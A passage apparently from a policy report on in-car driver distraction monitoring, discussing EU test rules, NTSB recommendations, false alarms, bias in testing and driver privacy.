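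Regulators have some reason to test only where drivers look. They need a repeatable test, and an inspector can time how long a car takes to respond when someone looks at the glove box. A test of understanding would have to establish what the driver knew at a given moment, and the best model in Biswas and colleagues' simulator was wrong about more than a quarter of road users. That is probably too inaccurate for a legal requirement.

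### Arguments for and against mandates

Voluntary measures have left large differences between cars. In 2017, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find better ways to detect driver disengagement than measuring steering force. It now classes five of their responses as acceptable and one as unacceptable. A mandate would also apply to the carmaker whose response was unacceptable. The NTSB also argues that Europe's rules prove the technology is mature enough to require. Those rules show that carmakers can meet the limits, but not that the warnings prevent crashes.

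False alarms are a serious objection, and the EU's test does little to address them. The European Commission's rules require carmakers to minimise false alarms but set no maximum rate. In the official test, a driver stares at points such as the glove box, their own knee and the central screen, and the car fails if it repeatedly gives no warning. There is no matching test in which the car fails for warning a driver who is watching the road. A carmaker that wants to be sure of passing therefore has a reason to make its system too sensitive.

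The test can also miss errors that affect particular groups of drivers. It requires only one driver, who by default has no beard and wears no glasses, hat or mask. Carmakers must separately document that their system works for a representative part of the driving population, but the authority doesn't have to repeat those trials.

EU law requires carmakers to let drivers switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time the driver starts the car. This compromise keeps the most distracted drivers from opting out permanently, while still letting drivers silence the warning if the camera reads their faces badly. Few of the Subaru owners in Cox and colleagues' survey had switched their system off, though they were not a typical group of drivers.

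Privacy is another objection, since the system points a camera at the driver's face for the whole trip. The EU forbids the distraction warning system from using biometric data to identify the driver. The system may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, within a closed system. The NTSB wants American cars to record more, because part of the car's data on the automation was missing in the San Antonio case. Carmakers can partly meet both aims, since recording that the car gave an alert eight seconds before a crash doesn't require a picture of the driver. But in the Philadelphia case, investigators could see the probable phone only because the car kept a picture. Without it, they would have had a record of a driver who was watching the road.
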